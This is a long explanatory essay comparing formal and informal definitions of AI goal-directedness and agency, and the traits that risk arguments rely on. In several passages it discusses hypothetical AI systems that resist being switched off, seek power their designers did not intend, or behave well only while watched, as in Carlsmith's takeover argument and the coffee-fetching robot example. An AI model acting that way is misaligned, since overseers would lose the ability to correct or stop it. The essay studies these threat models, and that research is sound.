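which takes every value between 0 and 1 as β varies. If the mouse really picks the cheese door with probability *p*, a prediction of q has an average log-probability of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest when q equals p, and guessing has an average of ln ½, so

MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that finds it 90% of the time scores −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693, or about 0.37, and one that finds it 50% of the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues work through an equivalent case, in which the mouse runs left or right, and their results match the formula, with 0.69 for a perfect mouse and 0.19 for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

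One mistake in ten thus lowers the mouse's score by almost half. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The paper notes that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, since halving β gives back the same predictions. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. A mouse that makes ten such choices perfectly scores 6.9, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

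MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world, where a traveller heads for a goal square beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. When they made the traveller act at random more often, its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 at 10% random moves to 0.2 at 50%. They also made the task easier for travellers that played optimally, by enlarging the goal region from one square to four. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, and the score for the intended goal dropped from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. When they instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the traveller always made for the nearest goal squares and so seemed strongly directed at those.

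MEG avoids the triviality problem by letting the researcher exclude the system's own actions from the variables that a utility function may reward. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. According to the paper, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. How well the exclusion works depends heavily on which variables the researcher keeps. For example, a heater might be stuck on in a room that is cold half the time and warm half the time. If the only variable is whether the room ends up comfortable, the heater succeeds half the time and scores 0. If the variable is instead the room's temperature, recorded as cold, comfortable or hot, then the utility function "the hotter the better" predicts the heater's behavior perfectly, and the heater scores 0.69, the same as a working thermostat. Rajcic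 and Søgaard find further conceptual and technical problems in the definition.

The measure also can't always separate a final goal from a means to it. If a system's actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. The paper treats this as an advantage because evidence of long-range goals shows up early. This overlap is less helpful for predicting what the system would do about tomorrow's state if next week no longer depended on it.

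### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

To make this precise, they give each variable in a causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of a mouse's movement is the mouse's decision rule. Writing D̃ for the mechanism of D, the basic test for a decision D is whether there is some other variable W, and two settings w and w′ of its mechanism, for which

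Pr(D̃ | do(W̃ = w)) ≠ Pr(D̃ | do(W̃ = w′)),

with every other mechanism held fixed. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the mechanism by intervening, and doesn't merely observe it. If the decision rule changes when W's mechanism changes, D may be a decision.

The test ends with two checks. First, the experimenter cuts W off from everything it affects. If the decision rule still responds to W's mechanism, the system cares about W for its own sake. Second, the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects. The response should now disappear, because an agent has no reason to adapt an action that makes no difference.

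The paper's mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for heading left. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse switches to heading left. It also switches if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice reverse most of its moves. When she makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. This test distinguishes final goals from means, which MEG can't do.

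The test avoids the triviality problem because it doesn't depend on whether some utility function fits the behaviour. A function that rewards the loose-wired thermostat for its exact clicks fits perfectly, but the thermostat would click in the same way if someone connected it to a cooler. Kenton and colleagues also claim two advantages over the approach of Orseau and colleagues. They say that when a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to shorten, and that an approach like Orseau and colleagues', which considers only what a system actually did, may classify the rock as an agent.

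The proof that the test finds the right agents relies on the strong assumptions that agents respond optimally to every change they learn about and that separate agents don't share a utility. When a robot and the human it assists have the same utility, the test wrongly merges them into one agent. The result also depends on how the experimenter describes the system. For example, a common type of learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that advises it. The test finds two agents in a detailed model of that program but one in a coarser model.

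MacDermott and colleagues objected that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. They drew their own mouse example in two ways that they consider essentially the same, once with mechanism variables and once without. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with these variables, while MEG gives both versions the same score. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the 2022 and 2024 papers.

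### A thermostat, a lookup table and a chess engine

The table applies the four definitions to a working thermostat, a lookup table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, and a chess engine that searches ahead. The thermostat's entries under the Orseau and Kenton definitions come from the papers, and the other entries follow from applying each definition to the case.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kosoy | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
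|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Near 0 | Maximum, with comfort as the target | Not an agent, unless one includes its designers |
| Tic-tac-toe lookup table | Agent | Low | Same as a search program that makes the same moves | Not an agent, unless one includes whoever made it |
| Chess engine | Agent | Low if only program length counts, higher if computation counts | High, with winning as the target | Agent only if it adapts to changed rules |

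Each definition gives a different result for the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. It scores near 0 on Kosoy's measure because hardly any behavior is easier to produce. On MEG it scores the same as the perfect mouse because it always chooses correctly between two options. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent when the process that created it is included. They draw the same distinction for a trained system that has stopped learning, and conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to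 whatever made them.

For the lookup table, it is important to distinguish what it does from how it works. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. It reacts to each position without searching ahead, and a mechanical account of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. The same reasoning makes the tic-tac-toe table an agent, but only because it plays well. Most lookup tables are incompressible, as *Goals and short descriptions* points out, so no goal much shorter than the table will account for its moves. Even a reward function designed to fit an arbitrary table would have to be about as long as the table.

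Kosoy's measure also gives the perfect table a low score, but for a different reason. It scores the policy regardless of how the system stores it, and a short program can play perfectly by quickly searching the whole game of tic-tac-toe.

MEG likewise can't distinguish the table from Shah's minimax program as long as the two play the same moves under the ordinary rules. MEG scores some moves higher than others. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw with best play, so against a perfect opponent the choice of opening is no evidence of trying to win. But if the opponent opens in a corner, only one of the eight replies avoids defeat, and playing it contributes at most ln 8, or 2.1 nats, to the score. If the rules are reversed, the two systems play differently, but MEG reflects this only if it is measured under the new rules. The causal test examines how systems respond to such changes,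 so only the minimax program passes it.

The definitions also disagree about the chess engine, which ought to be the easy case. A few lines of code can describe a complete search of the game, which would take longer than anyone could wait but would play at least as well as any real engine. If only program length matters, the real engine therefore scores low. Kosoy's penalty for computation rules this comparison out and raises the score. MEG should be high in principle, although MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. On the causal test, two engines that play identical chess could get different results. An engine that reads the rules from a file will play differently when someone edits the file. An engine with the rules fixed in its code won't adapt until a programmer rewrites it, and is then in the same position as the thermostat.

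### The convergence test

In the 1930s, mathematicians found that rival definitions of an informal idea agreed. They wanted to say exactly which functions a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Alonzo Church proposed the functions that one can write in his lambda calculus, a notation in which one can only define functions and apply them. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand's, described a class of functions that one can calculate from systems of equations. Alan Turing proposed the functions that a machine could compute by reading and writing symbols on a tape. These definitions look very different, but Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene proved that they pick out exactly the same functions. Each proof shows how to translate any calculation in one system into a calculation in another. If one system cannot compute a function, such as the one that determines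 whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, neither can the others.

Most people take this agreement as strong evidence that computability is a real property and that the definitions capture it. If each definition reflected only its author's preferences, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match on every function. We can apply the same test to goal-directedness. If it is a single fundamental property, separate attempts to define it should tend to agree on which systems have it, and someone should eventually prove that they must agree.

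Goal-directedness probably comes in degrees, so the definitions could agree without producing the same numbers. They would only need to rank systems in the same order, or give scores that never differed by more than some fixed amount. Such agreement is possible for a graded quantity. For example, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a constant, whatever the text. Kosoy claims the same stability for the version of her measure that ignores computing time. This is useful because it means her definition doesn't depend much on an arbitrary choice within it, but it doesn't show that her definition agrees with anyone else's.

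By this standard the four definitions don't converge. They broadly agree that random behaviour is not goal-directed, but on little else in the table. MEG ranks the thermostat level with a perfect mouse, while Kosoy's measure puts the thermostat near the bottom. A lookup table and a search program can tie on three of the measures and get opposite results on the fourth. The measures order the systems differently, so changing the scale or units wouldn't remove the disagreement.

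The definitions' failure to agree is more striking because they aren't independent. Kosoy and the three papers all drew on Dennett's intentional stance, and two of the papers share authors. These shared origins made agreement more likely, so it would have been weaker evidence than the agreement between Church and Turing.

The four definitions differ because they turn the same idea into different comparisons. Orseau and colleagues compare how well a goal and a mechanical rule predict the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing, which is much easier to beat, so a thermostat is a borderline agent under the first definition but gets the maximum score under the second. Kosoy compares a policy with the simplest one that does as well. Kenton and colleagues compare the system's behavior with how it would behave in a changed world. The definitions therefore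 measure predictability, difficulty or adaptation. These often go together in people, but a thermostat is predictable without doing anything difficult, and a mouse on ice adapts although its task is easy.

Someone who believes in a core could fairly reply that early definitions of computability disagreed too. In the 1920s, the class now called the primitive recursive functions looked like a natural candidate, until Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that lay outside it but that anyone could compute with enough paper. The candidate was too narrow, but its failure was not evidence that computability had no core. The definitions of goal-directedness may also be early drafts that further work would bring together. MacDermott and colleagues suggest running MEG on a system whose surroundings an experimenter has altered, which would bring it closer to the causal test. Kenton and colleagues consider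 their definition fully consistent with the view from decision theory, in which an agent picks a policy to optimise an objective. Disagreement among a handful of recent proposals is therefore only moderate evidence against a single property, whereas a proof that they are equivalent would be strong evidence for one.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 add new criteria without connecting the old ones. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) comes closest to building on earlier work. It adopts the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues and turns it into three conditions for what it calls functional agency. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require a system's rule for transforming its inputs to change with the system's own past activity. They offer this as necessary for agency but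 not sufficient. They list simple on/off thermostats as examples of both lower classes in their hierarchy, systems without memory and systems with memory but fixed rules, so it is unclear where thermostats belong. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that goal-directedness and autonomy can't serve every purpose people have for a concept of agency. They define agency by intentionality, rationality and explainability, and track it with "empowerment", which measures how much information a system's actions can carry to its later observations. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goal-directedness to a system's tendency to keep itself viable, and holds that agency requires something more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction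 for Computer Science* (2026) lists four elements, including goals, memory and a generator of policies, but calls the list a "conceptual decomposition" and leaves a rigorous formal model to future research.

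## Starting from what would make an AI system dangerous

In his comment on the literature review, Kokotajlo proposed starting instead from the standard arguments about AI risk and looking for a definition of goal-directedness under which they make sense. If there is no such definition, he wrote, "great! Those arguments are wrong then."

A researcher who works this way wants to know which systems would resist shutdown or gather resources that nobody meant them to have. A definition of "agent" is useful to her if it picks out those systems, so she doesn't have to decide whether a thermostat really has a goal.

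### Choosing a definition for its use

Kokotajlo suggested a starting definition that he thought probably matched how everyone understood goal-directedness before theorising about it. His paradigm case is a system that explicitly represents a possible future state of the world as its goal. It reasons internally to produce a range of plans, compares them by how likely they seem to achieve the goal, and acts by following the resulting plan. Any other system is goal-directed if it is relevantly similar to this one.

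The definition is incomplete until someone specifies which similarities are relevant. Kokotajlo saw this as an advantage, because it raises the question "Why do we care?" Suppose a firm has a program that orders parts whenever stock runs low. An accountant who wants to predict next month's orders can treat the program as wanting full shelves, so for her purpose it is similar enough to a human buyer. It isn't similar enough for an engineer who wants to know whether it would resist replacement, because that depends on whether it compares plans and whether any of those plans could concern its own removal.

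Shimi thought this definition looked like Dennett's intentional stance. Kokotajlo agreed that the two were close, but pointed out that Dennett's test concerns only how well we can predict the system, while his own definition allows a researcher to care about internal structure if her purpose requires it. Questions about danger may well require it, since a system that behaves well only while people are watching can have the same record as one that always behaves well.

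Shah took a similar view when he summarised the review for a newsletter. He accepted that the review's five tests might help in the search for definitions, but he would choose the definition that "makes the AI risk argument work best".

The best definition of "agent" should help engineers recognise dangerous systems in advance, as well as make it likely that an agent is dangerous. Suppose that companies will build 100 advanced systems, 20 of which would seek power in dangerous ways. If "agent" means anything that makes plans, it might cover 80 systems, including all 20 dangerous ones, so a quarter of agents would be dangerous. If it means a planner that also looks years ahead and understands its own situation, it might cover 30 systems, including 18 dangerous ones, so 60% of agents would be dangerous. If it means a system that seeks power in dangerous ways, every agent is dangerous by definition,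 but engineers learn nothing about how to recognise one in advance. The second definition is the most useful because it covers most of the dangerous systems with fewer false alarms than the first, and engineers can check for its traits before a system does any harm.

Shimi had bet that if the risk arguments failed under an intuitive definition of goal-directedness, that would count against them in general. Kokotajlo replied that it would be better evidence against them if someone tried to find a concept that made them work and couldn't. He later allowed that the two kinds of evidence might be equally strong, but he still wouldn't be satisfied until someone had tried hard to find such a concept. This seems right, because a determined search would test many definitions instead of only one chosen for other reasons.

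### Ngo's four steps

Ngo described his own version of the backward approach in four steps:

1. It is possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Dangerous systems of this sort broadly have certain kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent instrumental goals. Dangerous people share many of these too.
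3. By working out how such a system would need to think in order to be dangerous, researchers can identify traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's capabilities.
4. They can then try to design training processes that prevent some of those traits.

The first step claims only that such a system is possible. Ngo then works backward from harmful behaviour to its causes. He asks what kind of thinking leads a system to pursue convergent instrumental goals, and then what ways of building minds lead to that thinking. Each answer is closer to something engineers control.

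Ngo wanted a definition that would let people predict a system's behaviour from how it was trained, rather than from its past behaviour. He gave three reasons: nobody had an AGI to observe, a deceptive system might behave well until it had a reason not to, and anyone who built a dangerous system would need to know what to change in its training.

Shimi replied that researchers first need a definition they can check in a particular system, and can then study how training produces the property. Ngo thought the two tasks had to go together. A researcher would start with a tentative definition, find examples and counterexamples, adjust the definition and repeat. He wanted the examples to be systems that someone could build. A lookup table that plays tic-tac-toe would qualify, but one big enough to hold any possible conversation would not.

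The programme depends most on the third step. If every dangerous trait is also necessary for useful work, then training can reduce the danger only by making the system less useful. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that the features that make agency powerful for learning and problem-solving also make it a distinctive source of risk, because solving a problem requires a system to identify sub-goals and act on them. For example, a system that a hospital uses to shorten waiting times has to work out for itself that more operating rooms would help, and it could use the same ability to conclude that it needs more money or authority.

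In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith likewise expected planning to be very useful, since many of the tasks people want AI to perform seem to require or benefit from it. The system's time horizon may be a better candidate for the third step. In a later essay, Carlsmith saw no strong argument that a system optimising over an unlimited future would be commercially useful, and he thought many valuable tasks were short. Others, such as helping a company grow over five years, need a longer horizon. Shortening the horizon would therefore reduce a system's usefulness, but probably by less than removing its ability to plan would.

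### Six traits

Ngo's 2020 essay lists six traits that contribute to agency. He called the list a good starting point and did not claim it was precise or complete. Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can score high on some and low on others.

Self-awareness means the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A system that learned physics from abstract, third-person data could have a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the system and its outputs.

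In Ngo's sense, a system is good at planning if it considers a wide range of courses of action, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". Ngo observed that people also restrict their plans, often by considering only things they have seen other people do.

Ngo used "consequentialism" to mean that the system chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. Philosophers also use the word for a theory about which actions are morally right. People are only partly consequentialist, because they often follow rules, such as keeping promises, even when breaking them would turn out better. One reader of the essay added that people act from habit, instinct and imitation too.

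Scale is how much a plan's effects over large distances and long periods influence the system's choice. A system that cares only about small-scale events may ignore those effects. Ngo later conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name, because the trait depends on how the system thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table has a particular table in mind, and ordinary ways of getting the cup there. If she had to bring about world peace first, she would give up. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but she probably wouldn't think of it. Ngo thought this was because people usually understand a goal within its normal context, not because they have good values, and that an AI might do the same.

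Internal unity, which Ngo called coherence, means that the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best. People have less of it when they are conflicted, and a group of AI systems may have less of it if its members have different goals. Ngo said the system needs to keep the same goal for more than a few minutes, but not forever.

Flexibility is the ability to change plans as circumstances change. A system may lack it if its first plan was nearly always good enough in training. Ngo also imagined a group of AI systems that make plans together, so each can carry out a plan but can't revise it well on its own.

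### Scoring three systems

Ngo thought a calculator probably had none of the six traits. He thought a satellite navigator was consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, and might have some of the other traits slightly. The remaining entries in the table apply his descriptions to a typical coding agent, a language model that can read and edit a program, run tests, and try again when they fail.

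| Trait | Calculator | Route planner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | Almost none: it tracks the car but has no model of itself | Partial: it can describe itself as an AI model running on a computer, but not always accurately |
| Planning | None | Narrow: it compares many plans, but all of them are routes | Broad within software |
| Consequentialism | None | Limited: it picks the route with the best expected arrival time | Partial: it works towards a result, but also follows rules about how to work |
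| Scale | None | One journey | Usually one project, over minutes or hours |
| Internal unity | None, since it has no plan | High, because it has one simple objective | Moderate: it can lose track of a long task |
| Flexibility | None | Limited: it finds a new route when traffic changes | High: it can read an error message and try a different approach |

The coding agent has more of every trait than the route planner except internal unity. Averaging the scores would hide this, and it would also hide which missing trait is keeping a system safe. For the coding agent, that trait may be scale. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help it do better, but it may not have time to hack into other machines to get it. If someone puts the same model in charge of maintaining a product for a year, its score for scale goes up although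 the model hasn't changed.

The score for planning also depends on how the system uses its plans. Carlsmith points out that a language model may be able to plan without a planning process driving its output. It can write a good business plan because a user asked for one, without choosing its own actions to carry it out. A coding agent that writes a sensible list of steps and then ignores it is therefore weaker at planning than we would judge from the list alone.

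### Lists built for other purposes

In 2021 Carlsmith asked whether AI systems might take power from humanity, and he chose three properties to fit that question. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

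Like Kokotajlo, Carlsmith defined planning by similarity to a paradigm case, in his case the kind of thinking a human does when planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. A system qualifies if it is close enough to this to justify similar predictions, even if it has no explicit objective function and doesn't plan all the time. By this standard, AlphaGo is an agentic planner, but a thermostat, a forest fire and a robot that twitches at random are not. However, AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

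Carlsmith's later essay gives a longer list of conditions. The system must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose. It must also consider plans that involve seeking power in ways its designers did not intend, and it must care about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, were concerned with a wider range of harms, including delayed effects on society and the concentration of power in a few hands. They declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks, and listed four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination:

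- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

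Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

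*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, says there is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and uses these four characteristics as a loose description instead. That description was enough for the survey to find that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combines the grades into an "agentic profile". The profile is meant to help developers and policymakers decide how to govern different kinds of agents.

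The table lines up the traits that correspond most closely, although few of them match exactly.

| What the trait concerns | Ngo | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing outcomes | Consequentialism | Planning for objectives; consequentialism in the later list | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Making plans | Planning | Agentic planning | Long-term planning | No separate dimension |
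| Looking far ahead | Scale | Time horizon, in the later list only | Long-term planning | No separate dimension |
| Understanding itself and its position | Self-awareness | Strategic awareness | None | None |
| Sticking to a plan | Internal unity | Execution coherence, in the later list only | None | None |
| Choosing or changing its methods | Flexibility | No separate trait | Underspecification | Part of autonomy |
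| Acting without human control | None | None | Directness of impact | Autonomy |
| Ability and breadth | None | Advanced capability | None | Efficacy and generality |

All four lists include pursuing outcomes, and three include planning. This is only modest evidence that these traits are central to agency, because the lists aren't independent. Carlsmith considered his analysis most similar to Ngo's, and Chan and colleagues drew on Dennett and on the definitions of Orseau and Kenton.

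The other traits vary with the purpose of the list. Only Ngo and Carlsmith, both concerned with AI systems taking power, require a system to understand its own position. The two lists with broader purposes include freedom from human control, which depends partly on how people use a system. If a company stops requiring a person to approve each command a coding agent runs, the agent's impact becomes more direct, although its abilities and ways of thinking stay the same.

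Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, show how one of these traits, autonomy, can matter for a particular purpose. They gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and varied the system's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause of the losses than the AI, by 82 to 62 on a scale of 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI at 80 and the user at 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Who chose the means therefore seems to matter most for studying blame, but assessing the risk of AI systems taking power also requires asking how far ahead the system looks, which the experiment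 did not vary.

### Whether the approach goes in a circle

Shimi objected that the risk arguments lead back to the notion of goal-directedness they were supposed to explain. Ngo agreed that the backward approach would fail if it aimed to find one fundamental property, but he didn't expect there to be one. His traits also allow a more specific answer, because we can remove them one at a time from a risk argument and see whether the argument still works.

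The coffee-fetching robot's supposed resistance to being switched off depends on several traits. Without self-awareness, it doesn't know that the switch affects its own future. If it plans only routes to the coffee machine, it never considers guarding the switch. If it follows a fixed routine instead of choosing actions by their outcomes, it has no reason to protect itself. If it understands "fetch the coffee" only within its normal context, it gives up when someone reaches for the switch, as a person would give up on coffee if getting it required far more than a normal errand. Without internal unity, it may start to guard the switch and then drop the plan. Without flexibility, it may be unable to change its plan when someone approaches unexpectedly.

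Engineers could look for each of these traits separately. But the account is still partly circular, because consequentialism requires the system to compare the values of outcomes. A reader objected that this still requires an objective, and that Ngo had only made the difficulty less visible than Hubinger and colleagues had with their explicitly represented objective. Ngo answered that his version relied on the system representing the value of its choices, and admitted he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The backward approach splits goal-directedness into smaller parts, but one of them, consequentialism, still needs the explanation Shimi was asking for.

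### Whether the definition is rigged

The forward approach avoids tailoring the definition to the conclusion. Such tailoring would be a serious problem if the definition were the whole argument, but the definition only affects which systems we call agents, not how dangerous they are. In the example of the 100 systems, 20 were dangerous however we defined "agent".

Carlsmith's definition of a planning, strategically aware system leaves his argument with six premises to defend: (1) such systems will become feasible by 2070; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with serious effects; (5) this will go as far as permanently disempowering almost everyone; and (6) the result will be an existential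 catastrophe. In 2021 he gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which implies about 8% for the other five together if the first is true. A definition that built in the conclusion would have left much less doubt about those five. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Even a system with all the traits on Carlsmith's longer list might not seek power. He compares it to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. She can plan, understands her position and cares about her future. Whether she steals the money also depends on how content she is with her job and how much she wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. Carlsmith thought his own earlier work had been too vague about such incentives. In this case, working backward from the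 danger made the argument more demanding, which suggests he didn't choose the definition to protect his conclusion.

The worry does apply to anyone who changes the meaning of "agent" halfway through an argument. Someone could point to the products that companies already sell as agents and conclude that they will seek power because agents in Carlsmith's sense might. That follows only if the products have the traits on his list. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents satisfy many of his conditions on agency and motivation, but the argument requires all of them.

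A definition drawn from one argument may also miss dangers that the argument doesn't cover. Ngo notes that an AI might seek power for its own sake without having many of his six traits. An AI could also gain power without aiming for it, and he gives the example of a system that trades very well on the stock market without understanding how this affects society. Such a system could score low on self-awareness and still do great damage. A researcher who works backward from a danger can start again from this one, but she will then need a different list of traits. That list would include directness of impact, since the trading system does its damage by acting without a person in between.

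## Agency as a cluster of traits with no single core

People list different traits of agency depending on which danger they are considering. Ngo would expect this, because he doubted that agency has a core. In his comment on Shimi's 2021 post, he wrote that we shouldn't expect a formal or fundamental definition of agency, any more than of tables or democracy. He also compared agency to knowledge and morality, complex concepts that philosophers have spent centuries trying to formalise. He thought looking for a single property behind agency was "bad philosophy".

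He proposed treating such a concept as a "nebulous cluster of traits". A researcher works out which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, then does the same for each trait.

Democracy is a good example of such a cluster. Its usual traits include competitive elections, votes for all adults, a free press, independent courts, and governments that leave office when they lose. Some countries have all of these, while others hold regular elections but jail newspaper editors. A political scientist who studies corruption may care most about the courts and the press, while one who studies turnout may hardly need to consider them. The traits also affect one another, since voters can't punish a government for failures they never hear about. A free press is itself a cluster that includes censorship law, newspaper ownership, and reporters' safety.

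The traits on Ngo's list interact too. The coffee-fetching robot needs both self-awareness and planning before it will guard its off switch. Planning can be split into coming up with options, predicting their results, comparing them, and remembering the choice long enough to act on it. Researchers can stop splitting once they reach parts that they can find in a system or change by training it differently. Ngo thought that anyone who understood all this in detail would have a very thorough understanding of agency.

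He added that anyone who still wanted a fundamental property would have to deal with a set of problems called embedded agency. These arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on, whereas formal models usually treat the two as separate.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Philosophers' record with definitions gives Ngo some support. Livengood, whom Shimi quoted on Halpern's method, describes how Plato's early dialogues usually go. Someone defines courage or piety, Socrates finds a counterexample, and the other person patches the definition. This continues until everyone gets tired and leaves. Livengood sees a similar pattern in modern work on causation. In the 1970s David Lewis proposed that causation depends roughly on what would have happened otherwise. Critics found counterexamples, and he published patches in 1986 and 2000. Another appeared after his death.

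Yet knowledge and causation both have useful formal theories. Halpern's definition of knowledge helps engineers design network protocols, and Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. built their definitions of agency on formal models of causation. Ngo's argument would therefore be wrong if it implied that such theories were impossible. It is more plausible if he means only that no formal definition will match everything people call an agent.

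His examples are tables and democracies, which people make for their own purposes, so it isn't surprising that the words have vague boundaries. But "warm" was once just as vague. People in the same room disagree about whether it is warm, and a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it even when both are equally warm. Physicists nevertheless found a quantity, temperature, that explains many of these judgements and corrects others. It would have been wrong in 1600 to conclude from the vagueness of "warm" that there was nothing to measure. The vagueness of "agent" is therefore only weak evidence that agency has no core.

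### Two kinds of network

Ngo explained his view with two diagrams that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew for his 2008 essay *Neural Categories*. In Yudkowsky's example, a factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Most are either "bleggs" or "rubes". Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow, and contain palladium. The worker wants to use the features she has checked to predict the ones she hasn't.

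Network 1 connects every feature directly to every other feature. Network 2 connects each feature only to a central node, which represents whether the object is a blegg. With N features, the first network needs N(N − 1)/2 connections and the second needs N. For a hundred features, that is 4,950 connections compared with 100.

Suppose a reddish-purple object is furred and egg-shaped. In network 1, its shape and texture favour a glow and vanadium, while its colour counts against them. These influences pass back and forth until the network predicts both. In network 2, all the evidence flows into the central node, which shifts towards "blegg" and in turn influences the predictions for the unchecked features.

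Network 2 is faster and needs less computation. Network 1 may take a long time to settle, or never settle, and it can count evidence twice, as when a suspected glow makes vanadium seem more likely, which then makes the glow seem more likely. But network 1 is better at representing exceptions. If red objects never glow, even when they resemble bleggs in most other ways, network 1 can capture this with a strong negative connection from colour to glow. Network 2 can't easily represent this, because colour can affect its prediction about the glow only through the central node.

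Once the worker has checked every feature, network 1 has nothing left to work out, but the central node in network 2 can still be on or off. In his next essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a mind built like network 2 would therefore feel that a question remained: "But is it really a blegg?" He guessed that human brains are closer to network 2, and thought this was why people could know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass and still argue about whether it was a planet.

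The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose engineers know how far ahead a system plans, whether it understands its own situation, how it responds to obstacles, and everything else on the list. On Ngo's view, someone who still asks "But is it really an agent?" must have another question in mind, such as whether the system would resist being switched off or whether its user is to blame for what it did. These questions can have different answers, as they do in Yudkowsky's factory, where about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium but glow as often as the others. The worker should treat these eggs as rubes when she chooses a bin and as bleggs when she turns off the light.

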